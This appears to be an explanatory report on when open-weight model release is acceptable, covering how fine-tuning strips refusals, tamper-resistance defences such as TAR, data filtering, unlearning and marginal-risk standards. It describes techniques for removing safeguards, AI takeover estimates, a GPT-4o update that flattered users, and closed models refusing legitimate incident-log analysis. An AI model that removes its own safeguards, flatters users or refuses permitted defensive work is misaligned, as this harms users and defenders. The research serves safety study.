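# How hard must dangerous knowledge be to access before open model release is acceptable?

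## Why open release turns on how hard dangerous knowledge is to reach

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through the developer's own service.

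The difference matters most for a few abilities, such as helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations. Some safeguards for closed models run on the company's own servers, and a developer that publishes weights cannot rely on those. Hardly any capable model could be published if the rule were that nobody could ever extract dangerous knowledge from it, so a workable standard has to set how much effort extraction must take before release is acceptable.

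### What publishing the weights changes

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* compares a model's weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. The larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 has 116.8 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on high-end chips, or about 240 years for a single chip. The trained model is a file of roughly 65 gigabytes. It downloads in about an hour and a half on a 100-megabit home connection and runs on one data-centre graphics processor. The expensive training is finished by the time the file exists, and everyone who copies the file benefits from it.

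Most developers of these models, often called "open source", publish only the weights and keep back the training data and code. This matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* why risk is hard to manage after a developer releases the model file. Companies usually run closed models with filters, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. A developer can ship the same filters with an open-weight model, but whoever runs the model can switch them off. The developer also can't watch for misuse. A company that serves a closed model can check who its customers are, spot suspicious patterns and close accounts, whereas a downloaded model may run on a computer with no internet connection.

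Open release also makes mistakes permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that Casper and colleagues say is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. According to the model card, if attackers retrain the model for harm, OpenAI can neither add protections nor revoke access. A hosting site can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual misusers, but anyone determined can find a copy that somebody else saved.

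*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, points out that a company can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Managing the risk therefore depends on what the developer does before release.

There is also little time to make this decision. Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model's overall abilities similar to those of a closed OpenAI model from the previous December. If closed models are now reaching dangerous levels of ability, open-weight models with similar abilities may be months away.

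### What open release offers

The benefits of open release come from the same freedom to copy and alter a model that creates the risk. A developer who keeps a model closed because its safety is in doubt therefore gives up those benefits.

Open release most obviously benefits researchers. Some work on how models function internally requires direct access to the weights, which a closed service does not give. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims and attack a model with the tools a real adversary would use. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release in January 2025 let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier.

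Open release also helps protect privacy, because a hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential records to another company. Users can adapt the model to a minority language or a specialised job that the original developer would not have supported, and security teams can keep using it without depending on an outside supplier.

Openness also affects competition. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so most universities, small firms and poorer countries can build on a frontier-class model only if somebody gives one away. Companies' positions on open release partly follow their commercial interests. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories defended open weights in a July 2026 letter (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to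 closed models, did not sign.

The case that these benefits justify the risk is less settled than advocates sometimes suggest. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report* for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk of open release. But the passage they cite, by Bengio and colleagues, concerns models "not capable enough to be dangerous", and even there it makes the answer depend on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. For models that might be dangerous, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists among the often unresolved questions whether gains in privacy, cost and independence make up for losing the ability to monitor and recall them.

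### Refusing and not knowing

A model can fail to give a dangerous answer because it has learned to refuse or because it lacks the knowledge. The two cases can look much the same in ordinary use. Because of how developers build models, the difference shows when someone starts changing the weights.

A model learns most of what it will ever know during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes trillions of words or word fragments. Later stages use far less data and mostly shape behaviour. Developers show the model examples of good conduct, including refusals of harmful requests. This is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a smaller set of data. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model further, for whatever purpose they choose.

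Refusal training comes late and leaves the model's knowledge in place, so an attacker who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach the model that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can bring a hidden ability back.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five variants with added defences. For every model, at least one attack produced detailed answers to harmful requests while lowering its score on a general-knowledge exam by no more than a tenth. The models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, and the scoring rewarded answers for being compliant, specific and convincing, but not for being correct. The result is therefore limited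 evidence about danger, but good evidence that tampering can overcome refusals. CAISI takes the same view of much larger models, saying that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

Many users don't need to remove a model's refusals themselves. In May 2026, NPR found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose refusals someone had already removed with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Tse and colleagues note that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless data.

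Making a model ignorant is harder, and developers have two main ways to attempt it. One is data filtering, which removes dangerous material before pretraining so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology. They used a list of suspicious terms to find candidate documents, then a small classifier, a program trained to sort text, to decide which ones to drop. The screening used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the list caught, about 8 percent of the pretraining collection. This also removed a lot of harmless biology, as broad filters usually do. The filtered models withstood far more hostile retraining than models with defences added later.

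In unlearning, the developer trains a model on all the data, then trains it again to erase selected knowledge while keeping the rest. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls such methods promising but early-stage. It is difficult to tell whether an unlearned model has lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it, and in practice unlearning is often closer to refusal than its name implies. Casper and colleagues suspect that further training may never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

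A developer can combine several of these methods. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests and also filtered hazardous material, especially biological knowledge, out of its pretraining data.

A direct test of a model's weapons knowledge would itself be hazardous to write and publish, so researchers use proxy benchmarks, which test related knowledge that is harmless in itself. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology and laboratory techniques. Each question has four options, so random answers should score about 25 percent. A low score is decent evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger, because passing an exam on a subject is very different from doing the work in a laboratory.

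### Why zero access is an impractical test

Even if filtering leaves a model without dangerous knowledge, an attacker with enough suitable text can teach it that knowledge through fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at most make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". They are not sure that anyone can yet do even this. Even if a model resists thousands of steps of hostile training, each a small adjustment to its weights, the whole attack might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Gathering the right training data could be harder, but nobody has established how much of an obstacle it is.

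An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Much of the relevant knowledge is already in textbooks, scientific papers and websites, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use a passage containing the answer when given one. A search tool could fetch such passages automatically. A model without the relevant knowledge would probably search less well than one with it, as a layperson would compared with a specialist, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

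Stricter filtering removes useful knowledge along with dangerous knowledge because the two overlap. Some of the biology that helps an attacker also helps a vaccine researcher, and in computer security, attack and defence are even harder to separate. A developer could get close to removing all dangerous knowledge by cutting whole fields of science, but the model would lose much of what made it worth releasing.

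Closed models do not cut access to dangerous knowledge to zero either. Users sometimes talk them into answering, and thieves could steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that many companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through their services, and that researchers have used this to remove safeguards from several models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A company that runs such a service can screen the data its customers submit and cut off customers it distrusts, so the essay goes too far when it concludes that restricting open weights misses the real weakness. But the example shows that requiring zero access would hold open-weight models to a standard that no widely used model meets.

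### Three standards of difficulty

If safeguards can only make dangerous knowledge harder to access, a release rule has to specify how hard access must be, and for whom. There are three main ways to set that standard.

- **Recovery cost:** the rule sets a minimum for what an attacker must spend, in compute, data, skill and time, to restore a dangerous ability.
- **Attacker budget:** the rule describes an attacker with given money, compute, skill and time, and the model must withstand whatever that attacker can do.
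- **Marginal uplift:** the rule limits how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than with what they could already use, such as the web, closed models and older open-weight models.

Suppose a householder keeps a crowbar in a locked garden shed and worries that a burglar will take it. A recovery-cost rule might require that breaking in take at least an hour. An attacker-budget rule would require the lock to hold against a particular burglar, perhaps one with bolt cutters and ten minutes. A marginal-uplift rule would instead depend on what a burglar could do with this crowbar that he couldn't do with one from a hardware shop.

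The rules can give different answers for the same shed. A padlock that takes half an hour to break stops the burglar who has ten minutes but falls short of the one-hour minimum. An unlocked shed passes the third rule while the shop sells crowbars and fails it if the shop stops, even though the shed hasn't changed.

Developers can combine the approaches by assuming an attacker's budget and comparing the model with what is already available. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a private copy of the larger model, as a well-equipped attacker might, to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it then compared the result with open-weight models that people could already download.

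## Arguments over what counts as hard enough

The three rules protect people in different ways. A recovery-cost rule works if most would-be attackers give up once recovering the knowledge becomes expensive. An attacker-budget rule works if the developer has guessed correctly which attackers to worry about. Under a marginal-uplift rule, the developer accepts that some attacks may happen anyway and tries to ensure that a release doesn't add to them.

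### Raising the price of an attack

The argument for judging a safeguard by how hard the knowledge is to recover is that a developer can only make recovery harder, not impossible. Proud and Fram (2026) point out in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that even if a safeguard survived every kind of fine-tuning, an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* compares building a safeguard to designing a clock so that someone who has it and a toolkit can't make it show a certain number. An expert might eventually manage it, but a design that stops most people is still worth having.

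Proud and Fram express the goal as two conditions. The developer's changes must not reduce the model's useful abilities by more than a small margin. The model's score on the dangerous task must stay under a ceiling after any attack within a given budget, however the attacker words the questions.

The recovery cost and attacker budget rules differ because attackers may lack skills as well as money. A biology graduate may not know how to fine-tune a model, while a programmer who does may not be able to tell good training material from bad. A single price doesn't describe either gap in skill. If money were all that mattered, the two rules would be equivalent under the second condition, since a model that withstands every attack costing up to $10,000 has a recovery cost above $10,000.

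Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated. He proposes that they describe an attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would make it harder for developers to pick an attacker that suits the results, much as medical researchers register a plan of analysis before a trial.

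Neither rule accounts well for sharing. Tse and colleagues note that once somebody has made a harmful version of a model, others can pass it on. If one group spends $50,000 restoring an ability and posts the result online, everyone else gets it for free. The relevant attacker is therefore the most capable one willing to publish, who may have far more money and skill than the typical misuser.

### Judging a model by what it adds

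In the mid-2020s, marginal risk became the usual way to discuss open release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness against existing alternatives. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed version of this approach, a six-step framework adapted from threat analysis in computer security.

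1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk already exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond this.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond, including by using the models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the need for these steps with a study showing that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. At the second step, an analyst would find that the same information is on the internet. At the third, the analyst might find that defences are more effective later, when an attacker tries to turn information into a weapon. To support withholding the models, the study would then have to show that people get further with the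 model than with a search engine, which requires a trial with human participants.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't show on its own that open models increase the risk.

The framework can also weigh against release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to the automated search for software flaws and judged the added risk low, because such tools had existed for years and defenders used them too. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and the researchers saw no good defence.

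The 2024 finding on software flaws is now out of date. Early that year, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in cyber operations. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were about as capable as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Anyone relying on the 2024 finding would have to repeat the assessment.

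### Choosing the baseline

The second step requires choosing a baseline, and that choice can decide the outcome of the whole analysis. Suppose novices complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task 10 percent of the time with a search engine and 40 percent of the time with a new open-weight model. The new model adds 30 percentage points over the search engine. If novices already succeed 35 percent of the time with an older open-weight model, the new model adds only 5 points over that baseline.

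Closed models complicate the comparison because the result depends on their safeguards. A closed model might get novices to 50 percent if it answered freely, but only to 15 percent if its filters blocked most of their questions. A new model that gets them to 40 percent would then add 25 points if the filters work and nothing if they fail. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe, and say analysts should examine how well its defences work.

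When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, it gave more weight than in earlier releases to "differential harm", its term for the change in malicious abilities relative to existing technology. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI compared a copy of gpt-oss that it had retrained to be dangerous with both closed and open models, but it didn't retrain the three rival Chinese open-weight models in the same way. That probably made gpt-oss seem to add more danger than it did, so the comparison leaned towards caution. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that a comparison with existing models is "a moving target".

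One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers don't specify consistently which they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar distinction between fixed historical standards and marginal assessments. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows one way to build a fixed baseline. It first estimates the risk without language models, using the historical frequency of incidents, case studies and expert review, and then adds the models.

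A fixed baseline also has a defect. It counts risk from earlier releases against a new model, even though the developer can't undo that risk by withholding the new model.

### How small increases add up

Bengio and colleagues (2026) call marginal risk "one approach" but warn that small increases can compound even if each release looks acceptable. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10 percent, the final risk is about 2.6 times the original. Each release would pass a rule that allowed a 10 percent increase over current models. If the same limit were measured from a fixed date, the second release would fail, because it would bring the total increase to 21 percent.

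The essay *marginal risk is bs* adds that developers can get under any limit by splitting the same progress into smaller steps. A company whose next model would add 21 percent to the risk could release two models that add 10 percent each. Increases from different companies also compound, so if ten companies each add 1 percent a month, the risk rises by about 10 percent a month and more than triples within a year. The essay also objects on moral grounds that a laboratory with a 1 percent monthly chance of starting a pandemic is not excused because another laboratory is equally careless.

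Defenders of open release reply that withholding one model changes little if an equally capable one is already public, because an attacker will download that one instead. This is a good answer to the compounding arithmetic, since risk compounds when each model can do more than the last. Ten models with the same dangerous ability don't make an attack 2.6 times as likely.

A reader of the essay made a similar point about a different danger, that developers might build an AI system capable of killing everyone. In the reader's example, three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building such a system, and the first one built has only a 10 percent chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 89.3 percent with three developers and 86.4 percent with two, so the third adds less than 3 points. The essay's author conceded that harms overlap in this way. But a single developer in this example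 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 72 percent. Each of the three can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would barely help, even though together they create the entire risk.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* expresses the reply as a formula. If a model has usefulness *q* to some group, and the group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, then releasing the model adds *q* × e^(−λ*t*) to the group's expected capability after *t* years. With the paper's illustrative rates (0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders), release adds 39 percent of the model's full usefulness for the attackers after one year and 50 percent for the defenders. For opportunists who would hardly ever find a substitute, it adds nearly 100 percent. The paper assumes these rates and notes that nobody has measured the real ones.

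Whether the reply works therefore depends on the substitute. Withholding the open model still stops casual misusers if the substitute is a closed model that an attacker must steal or jailbreak, but not if they can already download another free model that is just as easy to run.

Even then, "just as easy" involves several assumptions. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) study companies that reserve the right to weaken their safeguards when a rival has done so. They find that this leaves risk unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. They compare the reasoning to a case in which five asbestos mines employed the same worker, and exposure at any two was enough to cause his cancer.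 Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable.

If those conditions hold, the reply is sound advice for one developer making one decision. But it doesn't show that the total risk is tolerable, and a rule based only on comparisons with current models can't determine whether it is.

### Greenblatt's cost-benefit case

In May 2025 Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its closed model, Claude Opus 4, would give novices significant help towards biological weapons. Soon afterwards the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, considered what would happen if models with that ability were released with open weights. Unusually, he put numbers on both sides of the argument.

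Greenblatt estimates that releasing such models openly would cause about 100,000 deaths a year, averaged over many years without a disaster and a few terrible ones. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thinks open release would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the expected loss is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. For its ordinary benefits to outweigh that loss, open release would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1 to 1 percent more than closed release of the same models, and he doubts that it would.

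Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits are probably larger, because open-weight models help researchers outside the big companies work on preventing an AI takeover and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at roughly 30 percent, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 percent of humanity on average.

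His practical advice is more cautious than this conclusion. He won't campaign for such releases, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and he thinks a company that decided on its own to make one would be acting aggressively. But he also advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against them.

Greenblatt's death estimate is rough, even under its own assumptions. An extra 0.1 percentage point chance each year of a pandemic that kills 30 million gives an expected 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the extra chance would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt does mention worse pandemics, and the possibility that one attack inspires others, but he publishes no calculation. He says his figure resembles those of experts whose work is not public. One reader calculated that 100,000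 deaths would add about 4 percent to the average yearly toll of epidemics since 1900. That comparison makes the size of the estimate look plausible, but it gives little evidence of how many people would attempt an attack, and Greenblatt says the estimate depends heavily on that number.

The choice of baseline also matters. Greenblatt compares a world containing such open-weight models with one where none exist and closed models have strong safeguards. He acknowledged that the second world might already not match reality, because he saw perhaps a 35 percent chance that o3, which OpenAI had released without these safeguards, could give substantial help. His figure of 100,000 deaths is also for having any such open models at all, and once one is public, a second of equal ability would add far fewer.

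The weakest premise in Greenblatt's argument is that open models lower the chance that everyone dies. In a world of 8.2 billion people, 100,000 deaths equal a 0.0012 percentage point change in that chance, so on his reasoning open release is justified if each year of availability lowers it by more than that. His conclusion can therefore hold even if his death estimate is ten times too low. But nobody can measure so small an effect, or even tell whether open models raise or lower the chance. Greenblatt accepts that they also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he considers probably bad. If that harm even slightly outweighs the help to safety research, open release both causes deaths and makes it more likely that everyone dies. He says that he doesn't fully justify this premise, and that the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed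 models.

He expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI methods by about half or can spread and sustain themselves without human help, and probably once they can significantly speed up research on new bioweapons.

Greenblatt's numbers support partial barriers more strongly than open release. He guesses that removing dangerous virology from a model's training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, even though an attacker could add it back. By his estimate, that would save 50,000 to 67,000 lives a year and make the model only slightly less useful for other purposes.

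### The case for full removal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also calls for cost-benefit analysis, but concludes that releasing the weights of a model able to create weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. On this view, a developer should publish a highly capable model only if it lacks the dangerous knowledge.

The argument is strongest when it starts from what a developer can know on release day. A developer who leaves knowledge in the model behind a barrier is relying on nobody ever finding an easy way past it, even with methods that don't exist yet, and can't withdraw the model if someone does. Testing offers limited reassurance. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A better method of attack can't uncover knowledge that was never in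 the model.

Knowledge that is only hard to access can also seem to have been removed, as in some unlearned models. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) describes a case in which researchers recovered supposedly erased information just by changing the question format. Proud and Fram likewise found models that refused direct questions but could still pick out the right answer from a list.

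Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model also makes an attacker's job harder. A non-expert who removes a model's refusals gets an expert's knowledge, but restoring missing knowledge requires finding the right material and judging whether it is correct, which is difficult for the amateurs Greenblatt worries about. Sharing is also less of a problem, because whoever posts a restored model must first have had the missing knowledge.

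Since attackers can put missing knowledge back into a model, the view is easier to defend if it requires only that an attacker get no dangerous knowledge from the model that he didn't supply himself. A very capable model may not meet even this requirement, because it might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary science it still knows.

The main objection to making dangerous knowledge harder to access is that it also hinders legitimate users, most clearly in computer security. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the commercial closed models the staff tried first refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines. If its developer, Z.ai, had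 removed everything the model knew about attacks, it might have been useless to them too.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to reduce this loss. Many large models consist of separate components called experts, only some of which are active at a time. The researchers move hazardous knowledge into particular experts and delete them before public release, while authorised users keep the complete model. This would preserve the knowledge for vetted defenders, but anyone who needs it without asking permission would still lose access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which itself proposes tiered access, reports official support for the objection: a US government agency concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights.

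Full removal makes the most sense for knowledge that could cause mass deaths and has few other uses. The case for it weakens as the worst outcome becomes less severe and the number of legitimate users grows.

### What each standard leaves out

The expected harm from a release depends roughly on how many people attempt an attack, how likely each is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Each of the three standards covers only some of these factors.

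| Standard | What it measures | Severity of the harm | Number of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery cost | What one attacker must spend to restore the ability | Ignored, unless the minimum cost rises with the danger | A higher cost excludes more people, but the rule doesn't show how many |
| Attacker budget | Whether one described attacker succeeds | Enters only through the choice of attacker and task | Ignored: the result is the same for one such attacker or ten thousand |
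| Marginal uplift | How much better people do than with existing tools | Ignored: a five-point gain counts the same for fraud as for a pandemic | Ignored, unless the analyst also estimates how many people would use the model |

The severity of the possible harm matters most in deciding how hard a developer should make dangerous knowledge to access. A barrier that stops nine in ten attackers may be enough against credit card fraud, since the tenth steals only some money. If the tenth could kill millions with a pathogen, that risk may be reason enough not to release the model.

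None of the standards accounts for what people lose when a developer withholds a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks. Greenblatt and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* do include the benefits, but both need numbers that nobody has, such as how many attackers would act only if the model were free and easy to download.

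## Experiments on restoring knowledge that was removed

A rule based on recovery cost or an attacker's budget requires measuring how much work it takes to undo a safeguard. To measure this, researchers act as the attacker and train a model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge, or lacks it, on text from the dangerous field. They periodically test how much of the ability has come back.

### How researchers measure recovery

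In each step of fine-tuning, the model processes a batch of text and its weights shift slightly towards predicting that text better. Researchers report the length of an attack in steps or in tokens (words or word fragments). Tokens are the more reliable unit because the number of tokens per step varies. In the attacks by O'Brien and colleagues, one step covered about 33,000 tokens, while a step of the original training covered 4.2 million.

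The most informative experiments compare the safeguarded model with a twin that the researchers trained in the same way but without the safeguard. The attack has fully succeeded when the safeguarded model scores as well as its twin. Training both from scratch is expensive, so the models in these experiments are small. Other researchers run the attack for a preset number of steps and report the final score. If that score is still low, they know only that the safeguard lasted that many steps.

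A poorly designed attack can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Fine-tuning has many settings, such as how far each step moves the weights, and a poor choice can make an attack fail. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that left the model's general abilities mostly intact. Even such a search can miss a stronger attack, and O'Brien and colleagues say that tests such as theirs give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

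### What the score shows

Most experiments on dangerous knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The biology questions are called WMDP-Bio. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) explain that the test assumes a model without the harmless expert knowledge around a danger would lack the hazardous knowledge too.

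O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can answer many questions on the biology exam correctly without the knowledge the exam is meant to test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, against 25 percent for random guessing. Three large models given only the answer options still scored between 50 and 55 percent. All three got the same 405 questions right, nearly a third of the exam, so the researchers removed those, leaving 868. Their unfiltered model scored 53 percent on the full exam and 43 percent on the shorter one.

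Even a real gain in knowledge doesn't show that a model could guide someone through the practical work. The exam may also make recovery look easier than it would be for a real attacker, because the attack text and the questions usually come from the same research project and cover the same topics. The experiments are therefore more useful for ranking defences than for measuring danger.

### Refusal training and model size

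Refusal training is the weakest defence because it leaves the knowledge in place. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested this on Meta's Llama 3 models in five sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They measured each model's knowledge with WMDP-Bio, and how often it complied with a separate set of 283 harmful requests, before and after removing its refusals. The knowledge scores hardly changed. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 percent of the requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95 percent. One of the removal methods needed only 51 training examples.

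Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied the share of exam questions a model answered correctly by the share of requests it complied with, so a model that answers 80 percent correctly and complies with 90 percent gets 0.72. With refusals in place, most of the models stayed below 0.05 whatever their size. Without refusals, the figure rose with size, because exam scores rose from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest. The researchers call the difference between the two figures the "safety gap". It also widened with size in Qwen 2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A developer who tests only the model with its refusals intact will therefore miss more of its dangerous capability as models grow.

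The figure is crude. Random guessing earns 25 percent on the exam, so a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would score 0.25. The exam questions are also harmless, so the figure overstates the danger if models do worse on dangerous ones. The trend with size is more trustworthy than any single value, and Hossain and colleagues found something similar in a small test. After the same kind of attack, the answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93 out of 1 for harmfulness, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

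### Training a model against simulated attacks

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build a safeguard that would survive fine-tuning. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. The training simulates a short fine-tuning attack and measures how well it worked. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well, and repeats this with other attacks. The training also penalises any loss of general ability.

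With one training objective, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the simulated attack, which then recovered. After the researchers changed the objective, the attack eventually failed throughout. They tested the finished models against up to 28 attacks, many of them not used in training, and reported resistance for up to 5,000 steps. In the same tests, a simpler method lowered a model's biosecurity score from 70.5 to 33.2 percent, but the attacks brought it back to 60.1 percent on average.

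Other researchers found TAR weaker and more damaging to the model. Hossain and colleagues tested a TAR version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. TAR lowered the harmfulness score after the worst attack by 0.12, but the model scored about 18 percent on a general-knowledge exam, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The harmfulness score measured harmful answers, not WMDP knowledge, so this result doesn't directly contradict the 5,000-step result. But O'Brien and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, and they left TAR out of their comparison partly for that reason.

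Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied each one to three models of about 8 billion parameters. No defence withstood all the attacks. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' exam scores from around 40 percent to below 10 percent, and those models still had average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70 after malicious attacks.

The defences did better against a weak attacker. In one test, Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2 percent of its training data harmful. After careful tuning, one defence cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it only got a Llama model down to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, no defence in this test, tuned or untuned, got the score below 0.82. Whether such a defence passes an attacker-budget rule would depend almost entirely on the attacker the rule describes.

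The choice of attack also helps explain why claims about these defences vary so widely. A review by Casper and colleagues found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last several hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also puts the figure for unlearning at several hundred steps. According to Casper and colleagues, methods that last longer tend to remove much of a model's general knowledge and fluency. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that attackers can sometimes get past TAR and a similar defence with far less effort than the designers assumed.

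### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model resists attack better if it never learned the dangerous knowledge. To build their filter's list of suspicious terms, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents close to the hazardous field. They kept 6,178 terms that appeared in such documents at least 40 percent of the time and otherwise in ordinary biology papers.

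In a trial, the list caught 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch, but 42 to 56 percent of what it flagged was harmless. The classifier is meant to prevent those harmless documents from being filtered out. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 examples, some labelled by experts. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, which took about five days per model on 128 chips. One model was trained on all the data, and another on data from which the strict filter had removed every document the list flagged. A third used the same strict filter for most of its training, but its final stage, which added extra scientific text, included some flagged documents that the classifier let through.

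On the 868-question exam, the unfiltered model scored 43 percent and the two filtered models scored 34 to 35 percent. On a harder version, in which a model can't compare the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. General knowledge barely changed. On a broad exam, the model with the weaker filter scored 44.7 percent and the unfiltered model scored 45.7 percent.

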